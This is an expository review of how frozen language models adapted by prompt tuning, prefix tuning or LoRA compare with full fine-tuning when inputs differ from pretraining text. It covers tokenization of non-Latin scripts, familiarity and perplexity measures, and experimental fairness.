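# Adapting frozen language models to inputs unlike their pretraining text

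## Frozen models, full fine-tuning and unfamiliar text

A pretrained language model has learned to predict text from a very large sample of writing, its pretraining distribution. People then adapt it to a particular task with far fewer examples, either by updating all its parameters or by freezing them and training a few new ones. How well freezing works may depend on how closely the task's inputs resemble the pretraining text.

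The table entry "name[The Punter], food[Indian]" does not much resemble pretraining text. It comes from E2E, a collection of restaurant data, and the task is to write an English sentence from it, such as "The Punter serves Indian food." In *Input-Tuning*, An, Li and colleagues (2022) gave entries like this one to T5-Large, a Google model with about 770 million weights that was pretrained mostly on English text. The words are English and the content is simple, but English prose almost never puts a field name directly before a square bracket. An and colleagues call such inputs unfamiliar, meaning linguistically different from the pretraining corpus. When the pretraining text is English, they also count French sentences and expressions in formal query languages as unfamiliar.

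A frozen model may fall further behind a fully retrained one as the inputs grow less like the pretraining text. One reason to expect this is that the fixed weights process an unusual input exactly as they did before, so the few trained numbers have to make up for any resulting errors. The clearest support dates from 2022 and concerns prompt tuning, which trains only some vectors placed before the input. For LoRA, which trains a small correction to the model's matrices, the results vary with the size of the correction, the amount of data, the learning rate and the task.

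### Tokens, bytes and embeddings

A tokenizer first cuts the text into tokens, which are pieces from a fixed list called the vocabulary. The vocabulary has about 32,000 entries in some models and more than 200,000 in others. Most developers build it with some form of byte-pair encoding. This method starts from single bytes, the units in which computers store text, and repeatedly merges the adjacent pair that occurs most often in a large sample. Frequent English words end up as single tokens, and rarer ones as two or three tokens.

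The embedding layer comes next. It is a table with one row for each vocabulary entry. Each row is a vector, or list, of *e* numbers (4,096 in the largest T5), so a text of *n* tokens becomes a matrix of *n* rows and *e* columns. That matrix passes through a stack of transformer layers. In each layer, an attention step mixes information between positions, and then a feed-forward step transforms each position's vector separately. Both steps consist mainly of multiplying vectors by matrices. These matrices and the embedding table contain nearly all of the model's weights. Pretraining sets the weights by gradient descent, which repeatedly moves every weight a little in the direction that makes the correct token more probable.

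Scripts that were scarce in the tokenizer's sample tend to be split into many tokens. Most current tokenizers accept any character, because each of the 256 possible bytes has its own token and a character without an entry is split into its bytes. UTF-8, the standard encoding, uses one byte for an English letter and three for a letter of Odia, the language of the Indian state of Odisha. Shravan (2026), in *BrahmicTokenizer-131K*, found no Odia tokens among the 131,000 entries of Tekken, a tokenizer from the French company Mistral. The Odia word ଭାଷା ("language") has four characters, so it becomes twelve tokens: the bytes E0 AC AD, E0 AC BE, E0 AC B7 and E0 AC BE. Eight of the twelve are E0 or AC, which identify little more than the script. A sentence of 37 characters becomes 99 tokens, three for each of its 31 Odia characters and six for the spaces and closing mark. Shravan's own tokenizer,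 which has 725 added Odia tokens, encodes the same sentence in 21.

Odia is an extreme case, but text in other scripts also takes many more tokens than English. Pramod (2026), in *Efficiency Measured in English*, counted 1.34 tokens per Latin-script word and 22.60 per Kannada word for TinyLlama, a small open model. Its 2,048-token window therefore holds about 1,528 words of English and 91 of Kannada. Mehta, Subramani and colleagues (2026), in *Defragmenting Language Models*, compared translations of the same sentences under the tokenizer of Qwen3, a much larger Chinese model. Odia needed about ten times as many tokens as English, and Hindi, which has plenty of text online, needed more than four times as many. Mehta and colleagues found that script predicted these higher counts better than the amount of text available in a language. They attribute the higher counts to vocabularies built from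 mostly Latin-script samples.

The software gives no warning of this problem. Some older tokenizers replace a word they cannot represent with an "unknown" marker, and engineers can count these markers. When Pramod ran Odia text through the tokenizer of mBERT, a 2018-era multilingual model, 87.9% of the tokens were unknown markers, and the text they replaced is lost. TinyLlama's tokenizer produced no such markers, but 93.6% of its Odia tokens were raw bytes. The bytes preserve the text, so a model could in principle learn from them. Pramod measured only tokenizers, and the counts do not show how much worse a model's answers get.

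A large share of single-byte tokens also doesn't by itself mean that a text is strange. *How Many Bytes Has a BPE Model Seen?* (2026) reports that they make up 18% of the tokens in English web text under a recent Qwen tokenizer, and 36% in mathematics, because digits and punctuation marks, which are among the most frequent tokens in the vocabulary, are single bytes too. Only bytes outside the basic English character set indicate fallback, and the restaurant entry contains none of them. A text can thus be unfamiliar because its tokens are rare, as in Odia, or because common tokens appear in an unusual order, as in the restaurant entry.

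### What changes during adaptation

Full fine-tuning starts from the pretrained weights and continues gradient descent on examples of the new task, with all weights trainable. This produces a new model the same size as the original.

Parameter-efficient fine-tuning (PEFT) trains a small number of parameters and keeps the rest frozen. In *Fine-tuning Large Language Models with Limited Data*, Szep, Rueckert and colleagues (2024) group PEFT methods by whether the trained part is in the input, between the layers, or in the weights.

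*The Power of Scale for Parameter-Efficient Prompt Tuning* (Lester, Al-Rfou and Constant, 2021) describes prompt tuning, which puts a *soft prompt* *P* in front of the embedded text *X*. *P* is a matrix of *p* rows and *e* columns, in effect *p* extra tokens that match no word in the vocabulary. The frozen model receives [*P*; *X*], and gradient descent changes only *P*. For the largest T5, a soft prompt of five vectors has 5 × 4,096 = 20,480 trained numbers, while the model has 11 billion weights. Prefix tuning, which Xiang Lisa Li and Percy Liang proposed in the same year, places trained vectors at every layer instead of only at the input, so it needs more of them.

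Adapters are small trainable networks inserted between the frozen layers. According to Lester and colleagues, an adapter changes the function that the model applies to its input, whereas a soft prompt leaves the function unchanged and adds to the input. People also use "adapter" loosely for any trained add-on, including LoRA.

LoRA, short for low-rank adaptation, corrects the weight matrices. For a frozen matrix *W* with *d* rows and *k* columns, Hu, Shen and colleagues (2021), in *LoRA*, train two thin matrices, *B* (*d* by *r*) and *A* (*r* by *k*), and use

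**W′ = W + (α/r)BA**

in place of *W*. An incoming vector of *k* numbers meets *A* first, which boils it down to *r* numbers. *B* then expands those into a correction to the layer's output. The setting *r* is the rank, the largest number of independent directions that the correction can have. The constant α sets its strength, and dividing by *r* keeps that strength roughly steady when someone changes the rank. Training starts with random numbers in *A* and zeros in *B*, so *BA* is zero and the adapted model begins as an exact copy of the original.

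Full fine-tuning of a 4,096 by 4,096 matrix *W* trains all 16,777,216 entries. At rank 16, *A* and *B* have 4,096 × 16 = 65,536 entries each, for a total of 131,072, or 0.78% of the full count. The correction touches every entry of *W*, but it can change the output in only 16 independent directions out of 4,096. A higher rank allows more directions but requires training more entries, and at rank 2,048 *A* and *B* together have as many entries as *W*.

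In their usual forms, all these methods leave the embedding table unchanged. Hu and colleagues trained corrections only for matrices in the attention step. A soft prompt gives the frozen layers extra input vectors, but the embeddings of "name", "[" and "The" reach the first layer the same as before.

In continued pretraining, developers take unlabelled text from a new domain or language, such as medical records or Odia newspapers, and train the model on it with the original objective before (or instead of) training on labelled examples. This is a choice about data, so they can do it with every weight free or with LoRA. Szep and colleagues cite work in which as few as 100,000 tokens of such text helped. They also warn of catastrophic forgetting, in which a model loses earlier abilities as it acquires new ones, particularly in longer runs.

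### Why people freeze models

The most immediate reason to freeze weights is to save memory during training. Common optimizers such as Adam store running statistics alongside each weight they train, which frozen weights don't need. With LoRA, Hu and colleagues cut the memory for training GPT-3, OpenAI's model of 175 billion weights, from 1.2 terabytes to 350 gigabytes. Their training also sped up, from 32.5 to 43.1 tokens per second on each processor, but *A Unified Study of LoRA Variants* (He, Ye and colleagues, 2026) points out that LoRA can slow training on a single processor, because the computer has to multiply by *A* and *B* as well as by *W*. Training speeds up mostly when the work is spread over many machines, because the machines have less data to send one another.

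Freezing has a much larger advantage in storage. At rank 4, the corrections for each adapted version of GPT-3 take about 35 megabytes, so a hundred versions need about 354 gigabytes, including the shared model. A hundred fully fine-tuned copies would need 35 terabytes.

The shared copy can also serve many customers at once. *DeltaServe* (2026) describes running requests for different LoRA corrections through the base model in one batch, with each request getting its own small correction. An operator with a single task can instead add *BA* into *W* once and run the model at its original speed, but then a batch can no longer mix tasks. Among the other PEFT families, soft prompts take up room that the input could use, and adapters add sequential steps to the computation. Hu and colleagues measured a slowdown of 21 to 30% from adapters on a mid-sized GPT-2 handling one short request at a time.

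LoRA training can even share the copy of the model that is serving users. *MOLT* (Yang, Kim and colleagues, 2026) ran LoRA training alongside a 24-billion-weight Mistral model whose weights take up 43.9 gibibytes. The trained matrices and the optimizer's stored data for them took up 0.4 gibibytes, although each training step also needed a good deal of temporary memory. The paper counts 256,295 PEFT adapters on Hugging Face, the main site for sharing models. With that many in use, a systematic weakness on unfamiliar inputs would affect a lot of people.

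### Two shifts and a change of task

Text is unfamiliar in comparison with other text, and researchers compare different pairs. A pretraining-to-task shift is a difference between the pretraining text and the task's inputs. For example, T5's pretraining text was mostly English prose, while the restaurant entries consist of fields and brackets. Training on some of these entries and testing on others of the same kind involves a large pretraining-to-task shift but almost no difference between training and test inputs.

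A training-to-test shift is a difference between the data used to adapt a model and the data used to test it. Lester and colleagues created one by adapting T5 on SQuAD, a set of questions about Wikipedia articles, and testing it on questions about school textbooks and biomedical texts. All of these texts are more or less ordinary written English, so the pretraining-to-task shift is probably modest. The subject matter changed between adaptation and test, and freezing can help with this kind of shift because a model with fewer trainable parameters is less able to memorise the quirks of its training set.

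*State-of-the-art generalisation research in NLP* (2022), a review that classifies such experiments, also separates the shift between pretraining and training from the shift between training and test. It counts a study under the first only if the final training and test data come from the same distribution; otherwise, the study has more than one shift. ToTTo, a collection of Wikipedia tables that An and colleagues also used, has both shifts because its inputs are tables instead of prose and its makers reduced the overlap in vocabulary between training and test. A result in which PEFT beats full fine-tuning on textbook questions therefore does not contradict one in which PEFT loses on bracketed tables.

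The task can change while the inputs stay the same, as when a model summarises a news article and then translates the same article into French. In practice, a new job often brings both new inputs and a new task. With the restaurant data, a model has to cope with the brackets and also learn what sort of sentence to write, so a low score alone is not enough to tell which was hard. To separate them, An and colleagues rewrote the entries as near-English, such as "name is The Punter, food is Indian", and kept the target sentences the same.

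## Measuring how unfamiliar an input is and how large the gap is

To test whether frozen models fall further behind on unfamiliar inputs, researchers need one measure of how unfamiliar an input is and another of how far behind the model falls. They use several such measures, most of which can mislead.

### Counting token pairs

An and colleagues score familiarity by counting. They take each pair of adjacent tokens in an input, look up how often the pair occurs in the pretraining corpus, and average the logarithms of the counts. A task's familiarity is the mean of these averages over all its inputs:

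**Fam = (1/|X|) Σₓ [ (1/(n−1)) Σᵢ log BiC(xᵢ, xᵢ₊₁) ]**

*X* is the set of inputs, *n* is the number of tokens in an input *x*, and BiC is the count of a pair.

In an example with invented counts, the input "food [ Indian ]" has three pairs of adjacent tokens: "food [" occurs 1,000 times in the corpus, "[ Indian" 100 times and "Indian ]" 10 times. The base-10 logarithms of these counts are 3, 2 and 1, so the score, their average, is 2. The pairs in "food is Indian." might occur 1,000,000, 10,000 and 100,000 times, for a score of 5. The difference of 3 means that the typical pair in the second input is a thousand times more common in the corpus. Without the logarithms, the most common pair would largely determine the average.

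An and colleagues also used a task that turns logical expressions into English. The original expressions score 3.2, a near-English rewriting scores 11.8, and a version with some of the names in romanised Chinese scores 1.1. The paper does not give the base of the logarithm, which affects the size of the scores but not their order.

Pair counts miss any pattern that spans three or more tokens, such as a bracket that closes several words later. One of the rewritten inputs reads "city that is birthplace of alice and that is birthplace of alice". Nearly every pair in it is ordinary English, but nobody writes such a sentence. Pair counts also miss meaning. If instructions define "red" as "stop reading", their pairs still look like normal prose.

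A single pair that never occurs would make the whole task's score minus infinity, because the logarithm of zero is minus infinity. The paper does not explain how it handles this. Two common fixes are to add one to every count and to replace zeros with a small number. If "Indian ]" had never occurred, the restaurant entry would score about 1.7 with the first fix and 1.0 with zeros replaced by 0.01. The choice of fix matters most for the least familiar inputs, which are the ones of interest.

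The formula also requires the pretraining corpus. Google's corpus for T5 is public, but most developers of current models do not release theirs, and a substitute corpus gives only an estimate of the counts. Counts also grow with corpus size, and a corpus ten times larger with the same mix of text adds 1 to every base-10 score, so scores for two different models are not comparable.

### Ratio or difference

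For the size of the gap, An and colleagues use relative performance, which is the frozen-model method's score divided by that of full fine-tuning. On translation into English the score is BLEU, which runs from 0 to 100 and measures how many short word sequences a translation shares with a human one. Their test scores give:

| Translation from | Prompt tuning | Full fine-tuning | Relative performance | Difference |
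|---|---|---|---|---|
| French | 29.6 | 34.5 | 85.8% | 4.9 |
| German | 24.5 | 29.7 | 82.5% | 5.2 |
| Romanian | 26.5 | 33.1 | 80.1% | 6.6 |

The ratio and the difference rank the three languages in the same order here, but they can disagree. A fall from 80 to 64 and a fall from 20 to 16 both give a ratio of 80%, but the first is a loss of 16 points and the second a loss of 4. On the logical expressions, prompt tuning scored 65.3 and full fine-tuning 69.4. The loss of 4.1 points is close to the 4.9 for French, but the relative performance is much higher, at 94.1%, because scores on that task are about twice as high.

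Ratios are also awkward when guessing scores above zero. On a yes-or-no task, guessing gets 50%. If full fine-tuning reaches 60% and the frozen model 55%, relative performance is 92%, although the frozen model improved on guessing by only half as much.

Noise in either score affects the ratio. If prompt tuning had scored 25.5 on German instead of 24.5, its relative performance would have been 85.9%, level with French. The order of French and German therefore depends on about one BLEU point, and An and colleagues do not say whether they repeated their runs.

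### Perplexity and the byte problem

Perplexity requires no access to the corpus. The model reads a text token by token and, before each one, gives a probability to every entry in its vocabulary. For a text of *n* tokens,

**PPL = exp( −(1/n) Σᵢ ln P(tᵢ | t₁ … tᵢ₋₁) )**

If the model gives every correct token a probability of 1/4, its perplexity is 4, as if it were choosing among four equally likely tokens each time. High perplexity on a task's inputs before any adaptation suggests that the pretraining text contained little like them. Each probability depends on all the earlier tokens, so perplexity also reflects longer patterns that pair counts leave out.

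Perplexity can misrank languages by familiarity because it divides the total loss by *n*, the number of tokens. *Apples to Apples?* (2026) reports results for GPT-2, which OpenAI trained on English. The model preferred a grammatical sentence to an ungrammatical one 97% of the time in English and 43% in Russian, below the 50% expected from guessing. Yet its perplexity on translations of the same sentences was 49.77 for English, 32.83 for Chinese, 12.22 for Arabic and 9.45 for Russian, which would make Russian the most familiar of the four. The total loss per sentence, before dividing by *n*, was 99.34 for English and 248.56 for Russian. Dividing these totals by the average loss per token gives about 25 tokens for an English sentence and 110 for its Russian translation. The Russian total is 2.5 times as large but is spread over more than four times as many tokens, so the average is lower.

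Byte fallback produces the same distortion. Tibetan characters, like Odia ones, take three bytes each. The first byte is always E0, and the second has only four possible values. Suppose a model gives the correct bytes probabilities of 1, 1/2 and 1/8. The whole character then has a probability of 1/16, so the perplexity is 16 per character but only the cube root of 16, or about 2.5, per token. In general, if each character takes *k* byte tokens, the reported perplexity is the *k*th root of the perplexity per character.

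Ballore (2026) uses this argument in *LLiMba*, which adapts a small Qwen model to Sardinian, to explain a puzzling result in *Adapting Large Language Models to Low-Resource Tibetan* (Chen, Lai and colleagues, 2025). The Tibetan study lowered a similar model's perplexity on Tibetan text from 2.98 to 1.54, but the model's translations from Chinese into Tibetan reached a BLEU of only 0.261. Ballore reads that score as out of 100, which is likely given the companion character-based score of 6.6. Cubing 1.54 gives a perplexity of about 3.65 per character, which is less impressive.

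But Ballore did not count the tokens, and Chen and colleagues write that the model's tokenizer already covers Tibetan script. If they mean that whole characters have their own entries, the byte explanation is much weaker. They could also mean only that the tokenizer accepts Tibetan, and counting the tokens in a few sentences would show which they mean. A model may also predict Tibetan well but translate into it badly.

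The fall from 2.98 to 1.54 is a real improvement, because the language and the tokenizer stayed the same. However, these figures cannot be compared with those for other scripts. Ballore's Sardinian model has a perplexity of 6.76, which looks far worse than 1.54. Even 3.65 is not on the same scale, because it is measured per character, and a token of Latin letters often covers several characters. Pair counts have a similar flaw, because a few byte pairs recur throughout any text in such a script.

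Many researchers report bits per byte instead, which divides the total loss by the number of bytes. *Lessons from the Trenches on Reproducible Evaluation of Language Models* (2024) describes this measure as independent of the tokenizer, but Schaeffer and Koyejo (2026) show in *Tokenizer Myths and Where To Find Them* that it depends on the tokenizer even for a single English text. They scored models that had learned nothing and gave every token the same probability. With two published tokenizers, each with 200,000 entries, the scores still differed by 0.88 bits per byte. *Apples to Apples?* points out that the measure is also biased across scripts, because a script with three bytes per character gets a larger divisor.

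*Apples to Apples?* recommends comparing the total loss on a whole sentence across its translations. In BLOOM, an open multilingual model whose pretraining mix contained no Russian, perplexity ranked Russian best of four languages, while total loss ranked the languages as their shares of the mix would predict. The method requires parallel text, about 500 sentences for stable rankings, and assumes that sentences carry similar amounts of information in different languages. It would also suit the restaurant entries and their near-English versions, which have the same content.

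### Distances for images and for facts

For images, researchers often use the Fréchet Inception Distance (FID), which compares two whole collections. Inception, a network trained to recognise objects, turns each image into a vector. Each collection then has a mean vector μ and a covariance matrix Σ, which records how much the numbers vary and how they vary together. FID treats both collections as bell-shaped clouds of points and measures how far apart they are:

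**FID = ‖μ₁ − μ₂‖² + Tr(Σ₁ + Σ₂ − 2(Σ₁Σ₂)^½)**

Tr is the sum of a matrix's diagonal entries. If each image were described by just one number, the formula would reduce to the squared difference of the means plus the squared difference of the standard deviations. With means of 3 and 5 and standard deviations of 1 and 2, FID would be 4 + 1 = 5. Two identical collections have an FID of 0.

Han, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Facing the Elephant in the Room*, used FID to study when trained prompts beat full fine-tuning on 19 image tasks. They note that their FID values were larger than those in most earlier work, which compared generated images with real ones, because they compared real collections with very different content. There is therefore no standard value that marks a collection as "far". FID also uses vectors from Inception, which was trained on photographs, so it may describe medical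 scans or satellite images less well. FID measures only the inputs, and Han and colleagues judged separately whether each task's goal was close to the classification used in pretraining or different, such as counting objects.

Wang and Li (2024), in *Semantic are Beacons*, define a distance for teaching models facts. Suppose a model answers a question about the US president with "Donald Trump", and the trainer wants "Joe Biden". Wang and Li look up both answers in the model's embedding table, average the vectors where an answer has several tokens, and compute the target semantic distance:

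**dist = 1 − cos(EMB(old answer), EMB(target answer))**

The cosine is 1 when two vectors point in the same direction and 0 when they are at right angles, so identical answers have a distance of 0. The formula does not include the question, so a plain English question can still have a distant target. Wang and Li found that PEFT learned facts less accurately than full fine-tuning, with sharp drops at both short and long distances. These results concern how far the answer has to move, so they are not evidence for or against claims about unfamiliar inputs.

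### What a fair comparison needs

Even with good measures, a comparison is not very informative if one method had worse settings. The setting most likely to cause this is the learning rate, which controls how far each training step moves the weights. *LoRA Without Regret*, an article from the AI company Thinking Machines, tried a range of rates for every setup and found that the best rate for LoRA was about ten times the best rate for full fine-tuning. The company's documentation, *lora primer*, warns that people often keep their old rate when they switch to LoRA.

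In *Task Format as a Factor in Adaptation*, Alderete, Betageri and colleagues (2026) trained models of 400 million weights to classify prompts as safe or unsafe. At conventional learning rates, full fine-tuning led LoRA by 2 to 3 percentage points. On the encoder, the version that reads text in both directions at once, the lead disappeared when the same search chose the learning rates for both methods. The researchers fixed in advance how small a difference would count as a tie and ran most setups with 15 random seeds. They did not repeat the search for the text-generating version, so its gap may or may not have the same cause. Learning rates also affect comparisons among LoRA variants. *Learning Rate Matters* (2026) reports that different variants reach similar scores once each has its own tuned rate.

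In tests on unfamiliar inputs, An and colleagues ran the same learning-rate search for every method, but Ballore used a single seed and preset learning rates. Those rates were 0.00001 for full fine-tuning and 0.0002 for ordinary LoRA, so differences between those two methods may partly reflect the rates.

Searching for the best rate can bias the result. *LoRA's Second Descent Extends Beyond Parameter Parity* (2026) notes that a rate looks better than it is on the seeds used to select it, and reports a tie between LoRA and full fine-tuning that did not recur on fresh seeds. Researchers should therefore choose the rate on one set of runs and report the score from another.

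A LoRA comparison also needs to include several ranks. If LoRA loses at rank 8, the correction may have been too small for the amount of training data, and testing only one rank can't distinguish that from an effect of unfamiliar inputs. Thinking Machines tested ranks from 1 to 512. The choice of matrices also matters. In one of their experiments, LoRA on the attention matrices alone did worse than LoRA on the feed-forward matrices alone, with about the same number of trained parameters.

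The methods should also train on the same examples, and the amount of data should not vary with unfamiliarity. An and colleagues had about 2 million training sentences each for French and German but only about 400,000 for Romanian. If the gap depends on the amount of data, as Han and colleagues found for images, the Romanian result reflects both the language's unfamiliarity and its smaller training set.

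Training runs need repeating with different seeds because the seed, which sets the random starting values and usually the order of the examples, can change the result a great deal. *S0 Tuning* (2026) trained LoRA at rank 64 on a Qwen model ten times, with the same data, learning rate and number of steps. The change in the model's score on a set of programming problems ranged from −41.7 to +13.1 points. Eight runs made the model worse and two made it better, so a researcher with one run could have reported a loss or a gain. A spread this wide may be a sign of a badly chosen learning rate. Alderete and colleagues cite a 2021 simulation by Bouthillier and colleagues in which comparisons with one run per method missed three in four real improvements.

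Finally, showing that the gap grows with unfamiliarity requires testing more than two levels of unfamiliarity. With only one familiar and one unfamiliar task, any other difference between them, such as length or difficulty, could explain the result. A better test changes a single task in steps and keeps the outputs fixed. An and colleagues did this with four versions of the restaurant entries: the near-English one, the original, one with French field names, and one with French field names and values.

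## Prompt tuning on translation, tables and logical forms

An and colleagues compared prompt tuning with full fine-tuning on T5-Large, both across three translation tasks and within single tasks whose inputs they rewrote to be more or less familiar to the model. The rewriting experiments are better evidence, because French, German and Romanian differ in more than how often their words appear in English web text.

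### Translation into English

On the translation tasks, relative performance falls as the language becomes less familiar, from French to German to Romanian. Random variation in the fully fine-tuned scores probably does not explain this. *Exploring the Limits of Transfer Learning with a Unified Text-to-Text Transformer* (2019), which introduced T5, reports a standard deviation of about 0.1 BLEU on each of these language pairs across ten training runs of a smaller version of the model. Scores from soft prompts can vary much more. In *Delta Tuning* (2022), a large comparison of PEFT methods, T5-Base with prompt tuning had an average score of 34 on judging whether sentences were grammatical, with a standard deviation of 18.6 across seeds.

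The Romanian training set was also much smaller than the other two, and it is hard to tell which method this favoured. Full fine-tuning can learn translation almost from nothing if it has enough examples. Google's small T5 scored 39.77 on English to French without pretraining and 39.82 with it, but on Romanian pretraining raised the score from 24.04 to 27.65. More data should therefore widen the gap between the methods on French and German, which makes the larger gap on Romanian more striking. However, *From Weights to Activations* (2026), a review of adaptation methods, cites work in which prompt tuning also needed a lot of labelled data. If that was true here, the small Romanian set would have limited the soft prompt.

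T5 may also have learned some translation before the experiment began. Google's researchers filtered the web text for English, but they pretrained the final models on a mixture of that text and supervised tasks, including translation from English into French, German and Romanian. For T5-Large, the mixture had about one French pair and one German pair for every nine passages of web text. Hugging Face's *t5-large* page also describes such a mixture. An and colleagues translated from French into English, but the model had still been trained on French words. Their pair counts leave out this training if they come only from the English web text.

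Google later released T5.1.1, which was pretrained without the supervised tasks, and An and colleagues do not state which release they used. T5.1.1 would remove the translation problem, but Lester and colleagues found that prompt tuning worked on only two of its five sizes until they gave the models extra training at continuing ordinary text. Before that, the mid-sized models never produced a valid answer on many tasks. A poor prompt-tuning score could therefore come from the release as well as from the input.

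A wider translation study points to a language's dissimilarity to English as a different cause. *When does Parameter-Efficient Transfer Learning Work for Machine Translation?* (Üstün and Cooper Stickland, 2022) paired ten languages with English and used only transcripts of TED talks, so the subject matter stayed the same. Its two models, mBART and M2M-100, had seen all the languages in pretraining. With small adapters of about 320,000 trained parameters, mBART reached 78% of the full fine-tuning score on Italian to English and 69% on Turkish to English. Over the ten languages, relative performance fell as the language became less similar to English, with a correlation of −0.85. With about 50 million trained parameters, the adapters reached 99% on Italian and 97% on Turkish. All methods had the same maximum learning rate, which may have hurt the small adapters.

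This result concerns the distance between the source and target languages, which is different from unfamiliarity. Üstün and Cooper Stickland also translated into Finnish from English and from Estonian, a close relative of Finnish. The small adapters lost less with Estonian, although mBART had almost certainly read far more English. The pretraining task also mattered. M2M-100, which was pretrained on translation, reached 89% on Turkish with the same small adapters, twenty points more than mBART. T5's three languages also differ in how close they are to English, so the trend that An and colleagues found could reflect language distance, the amount of translation practice or familiarity.

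### The same data, rewritten

The rewriting experiments avoid most of these problems because they change only the form of the input and keep the content, target sentences and number of examples the same.

An and colleagues plotted the results for the four versions of the restaurant data but did not list the numbers. Prompt tuning's relative performance is lower on the original entries than on the near-English ones, and it falls further as French replaces the field names and then the values.

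They also rewrote ONR, the set of logical expressions that the model has to turn into English questions or descriptions. In the least familiar version they replaced function names with Pinyin, the standard romanisation of Chinese, so that a function named for a birthplace might be called "chushengdi". The task then has three versions:

| Version of the input | Familiarity | Relative performance |
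|---|---|---|
| Near-English wording | 11.8 | 97.1% |
| Original expressions | 3.2 | 94.1% |
| Function names in Pinyin | 1.1 | 89.3% |

A soft prompt nearly matches full fine-tuning when the expression reads almost like English, but is more than a tenth behind when the function names are in Pinyin. This is the best single piece of evidence that frozen models fall further behind fine-tuned ones on unfamiliar inputs.

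The versions differ in more than familiarity, though. Relative performance falls by three points when familiarity drops from 11.8 to 3.2, and by almost five with the much smaller drop from 3.2 to 1.1. Three data points are too few to show whether this is one curve or two different effects, especially when each score may come from a single run. A second effect could be that the function names lose their meaning. The model can use an English function name to work out which word to put in the answer, but unless it knows some Chinese, it has to learn what each Pinyin name stands for from the training examples.

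The French restaurant entries have a similar problem. To write that a place serves Indian food, the model must translate "indienne" as well as turn a table into a sentence. The near-English versions may also be easier because a model can get much of the answer right by copying the input, which has little to do with pair counts. Copying helps both methods, but may help the weaker one more.

Rewriting structured data as English helps on some tasks but not others. In *UNIFIEDSKG* (2022), a benchmark of 21 tasks built on tables, databases and similar sources, researchers used templates to turn the structured part of the input into sentences, then trained T5 on at most about a thousand examples per task. Accuracy rose from 59.2% to 63.2% on questions about Wikipedia tables, stayed level on checking statements against tables (58.8% and 58.6%), and fell from 40.2% to 38.6% on writing database queries.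 This experiment did not compare a frozen model with a fully trained one, so it does not directly measure the gap between them.

### Whether a larger model helps

An and colleagues tested whether a larger frozen model handles unusual inputs better, using the original restaurant data. Prompt tuning scored 64.5 BLEU with T5-Large and 65.6 with T5-11B, which has about fourteen times as many weights. Full fine-tuning of T5-Large scored higher, at 68.1 in the paper's table and 68.5 in its text. The figure in the text probably comes from the wrong row, since the table lists 68.5 for GPT-2 Large. With either figure, the larger model closed only about 30% of the gap between prompt tuning and fine-tuning T5-Large.

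Lester and colleagues' results from a year earlier look quite different. On SuperGLUE, a set of eight English tasks such as answering yes-or-no questions about a passage, small T5 models did clearly worse with a soft prompt than with full fine-tuning. The gap narrowed as the models grew, and at 11 billion weights prompt tuning matched full fine-tuning, even when the fine-tuned model had trained on all eight tasks at once.

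An and colleagues explain the difference by the inputs, which are ordinary English in SuperGLUE but not in the restaurant data. But the outputs differ too, since most SuperGLUE answers are labels of one or two words and the restaurant task needs a whole sentence. Table-to-text scores also seem to grow little with model size under any method. In *UNIFIEDSKG*, full fine-tuning scored 48.3 on the ToTTo tables with T5-Base, and 48.95 with both T5-Large and the 3-billion-weight version. The one-point rise on the restaurant data may be about the most a larger model can gain on such a task. An and colleagues' comparison would have been more informative if it had included a fully fine-tuned T5-11B beside the frozen one, and the near-English entries at both sizes.

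Prompt tuning on small models also does poorly on plain English. *Delta Tuning* covers more than 100 tasks, mostly in English. With T5-Base, prompt tuning averaged 48.8, against 68.0 for full fine-tuning. On one task, the model decides whether one sentence follows from another, with three possible answers. Prompt tuning scored 35.4 on it, close to guessing, while full fine-tuning scored 86.4. With T5-Large, prompt tuning rose to 86.1 on that task and to 65.9 on average. Comparing these T5-Large scores with the full fine-tuning scores slightly favors prompt tuning, because the full fine-tuning scores are for the smaller T5-Base.

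Prompt tuning of T5-Large still scored far below full fine-tuning of T5-Base on some tasks, and unfamiliar text is at most one of the causes. On ASLG-PC12, which pairs English sentences with glosses, a written notation for American Sign Language, the scores were 44.1 and 92.9. The gap was about as wide, at 26.1 against 70.3, on filling in a missing word in simple commonsense statements, which are in plain English.

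### Trained vectors at every layer

In *Prefix-Tuning* (2021), Li and Liang tested their method on the same restaurant data, in a slightly different format ("name : The Eagle type : coffee shop"). On GPT-2 Large, prefix-tuning scored 70.3 BLEU and full fine-tuning scored 68.5, so the frozen model did better on inputs that Li and Liang call unnatural.

They also tried training only the vectors at the input, which amounts to prompt tuning. On the restaurant data, GPT-2 Medium scored 62.2 with ten vectors and 61.9 with twenty, against 69.7 for prefix tuning and 68.2 for full fine-tuning. Freezing the weights did no harm by itself, so the lower scores seem to come from where the trained vectors sit.

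One comparison in the same paper counts against the familiarity account. On XSum, a set of BBC news articles to summarise, prefix tuning fell slightly short of full fine-tuning (36.05 against 37.25 on ROUGE-L, which measures overlap with a reference summary). News articles are far closer to ordinary web text than restaurant tables are, yet the frozen model did worse on them relative to full fine-tuning. Li and Liang list other differences that could account for this: XSum has four times as many examples, its inputs are 17 times longer, and summarising may be harder. They also used a different base model, BART, for the news articles.

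*UNIFIEDSKG* reports the broadest test on structured inputs. T5-Base was trained separately on each of the 21 tasks, once with full fine-tuning and once with a prefix of ten vectors per layer. The averages were 60.82 for full fine-tuning and 60.76 for prefix tuning, which suggests that unfamiliar formats are not a serious handicap for frozen models in general.

Some individual results are more telling than the average:

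| Task | Full fine-tuning | Prefix tuning |
|---|---|---|
| Describe a program-like logical form (Logic2Text) | 92.15 | 95.25 |
| Describe a database query (SQL2Text) | 93.69 | 94.50 |
| Describe facts given as triples (DART) | 50.62 | 50.33 |
| Describe highlighted table cells (ToTTo) | 48.29 | 45.70 |
| Answer a series of questions about a table (SQA) | 49.49 | 44.81 |

Prefix tuning scored higher than full fine-tuning on Logic2Text and SQL2Text, the tasks most similar to ONR. Full fine-tuning scored higher on ToTTo and SQA, where the inputs are Wikipedia tables. These scores are from the development data, which the researchers also used to decide when to stop training. Prefix tuning also took five to ten times as many training steps, so a comparison with equal steps could easily have shown a gap between the methods.

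The evidence thus supports the claim mainly for vectors at the input. *A Survey on Prompt Tuning* (2025) reports similar results for P-Tuning v2, which also trains vectors in every layer. P-Tuning v2 did about as well as full fine-tuning on models with 330 million to 10 billion weights, but it may do worse on tasks that label every word in a sentence, particularly with smaller models.

### Newer models

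Nobody appears to have repeated the rewriting experiments on a model from 2025 or 2026. *From Weights to Activations* (April 2026) still cites Lester and colleagues' 2021 results as its evidence that prompt tuning performs comparably to full fine-tuning. All ten data points from An and colleagues' two kinds of experiment come from T5-Large, which was already more than two years old at the time.

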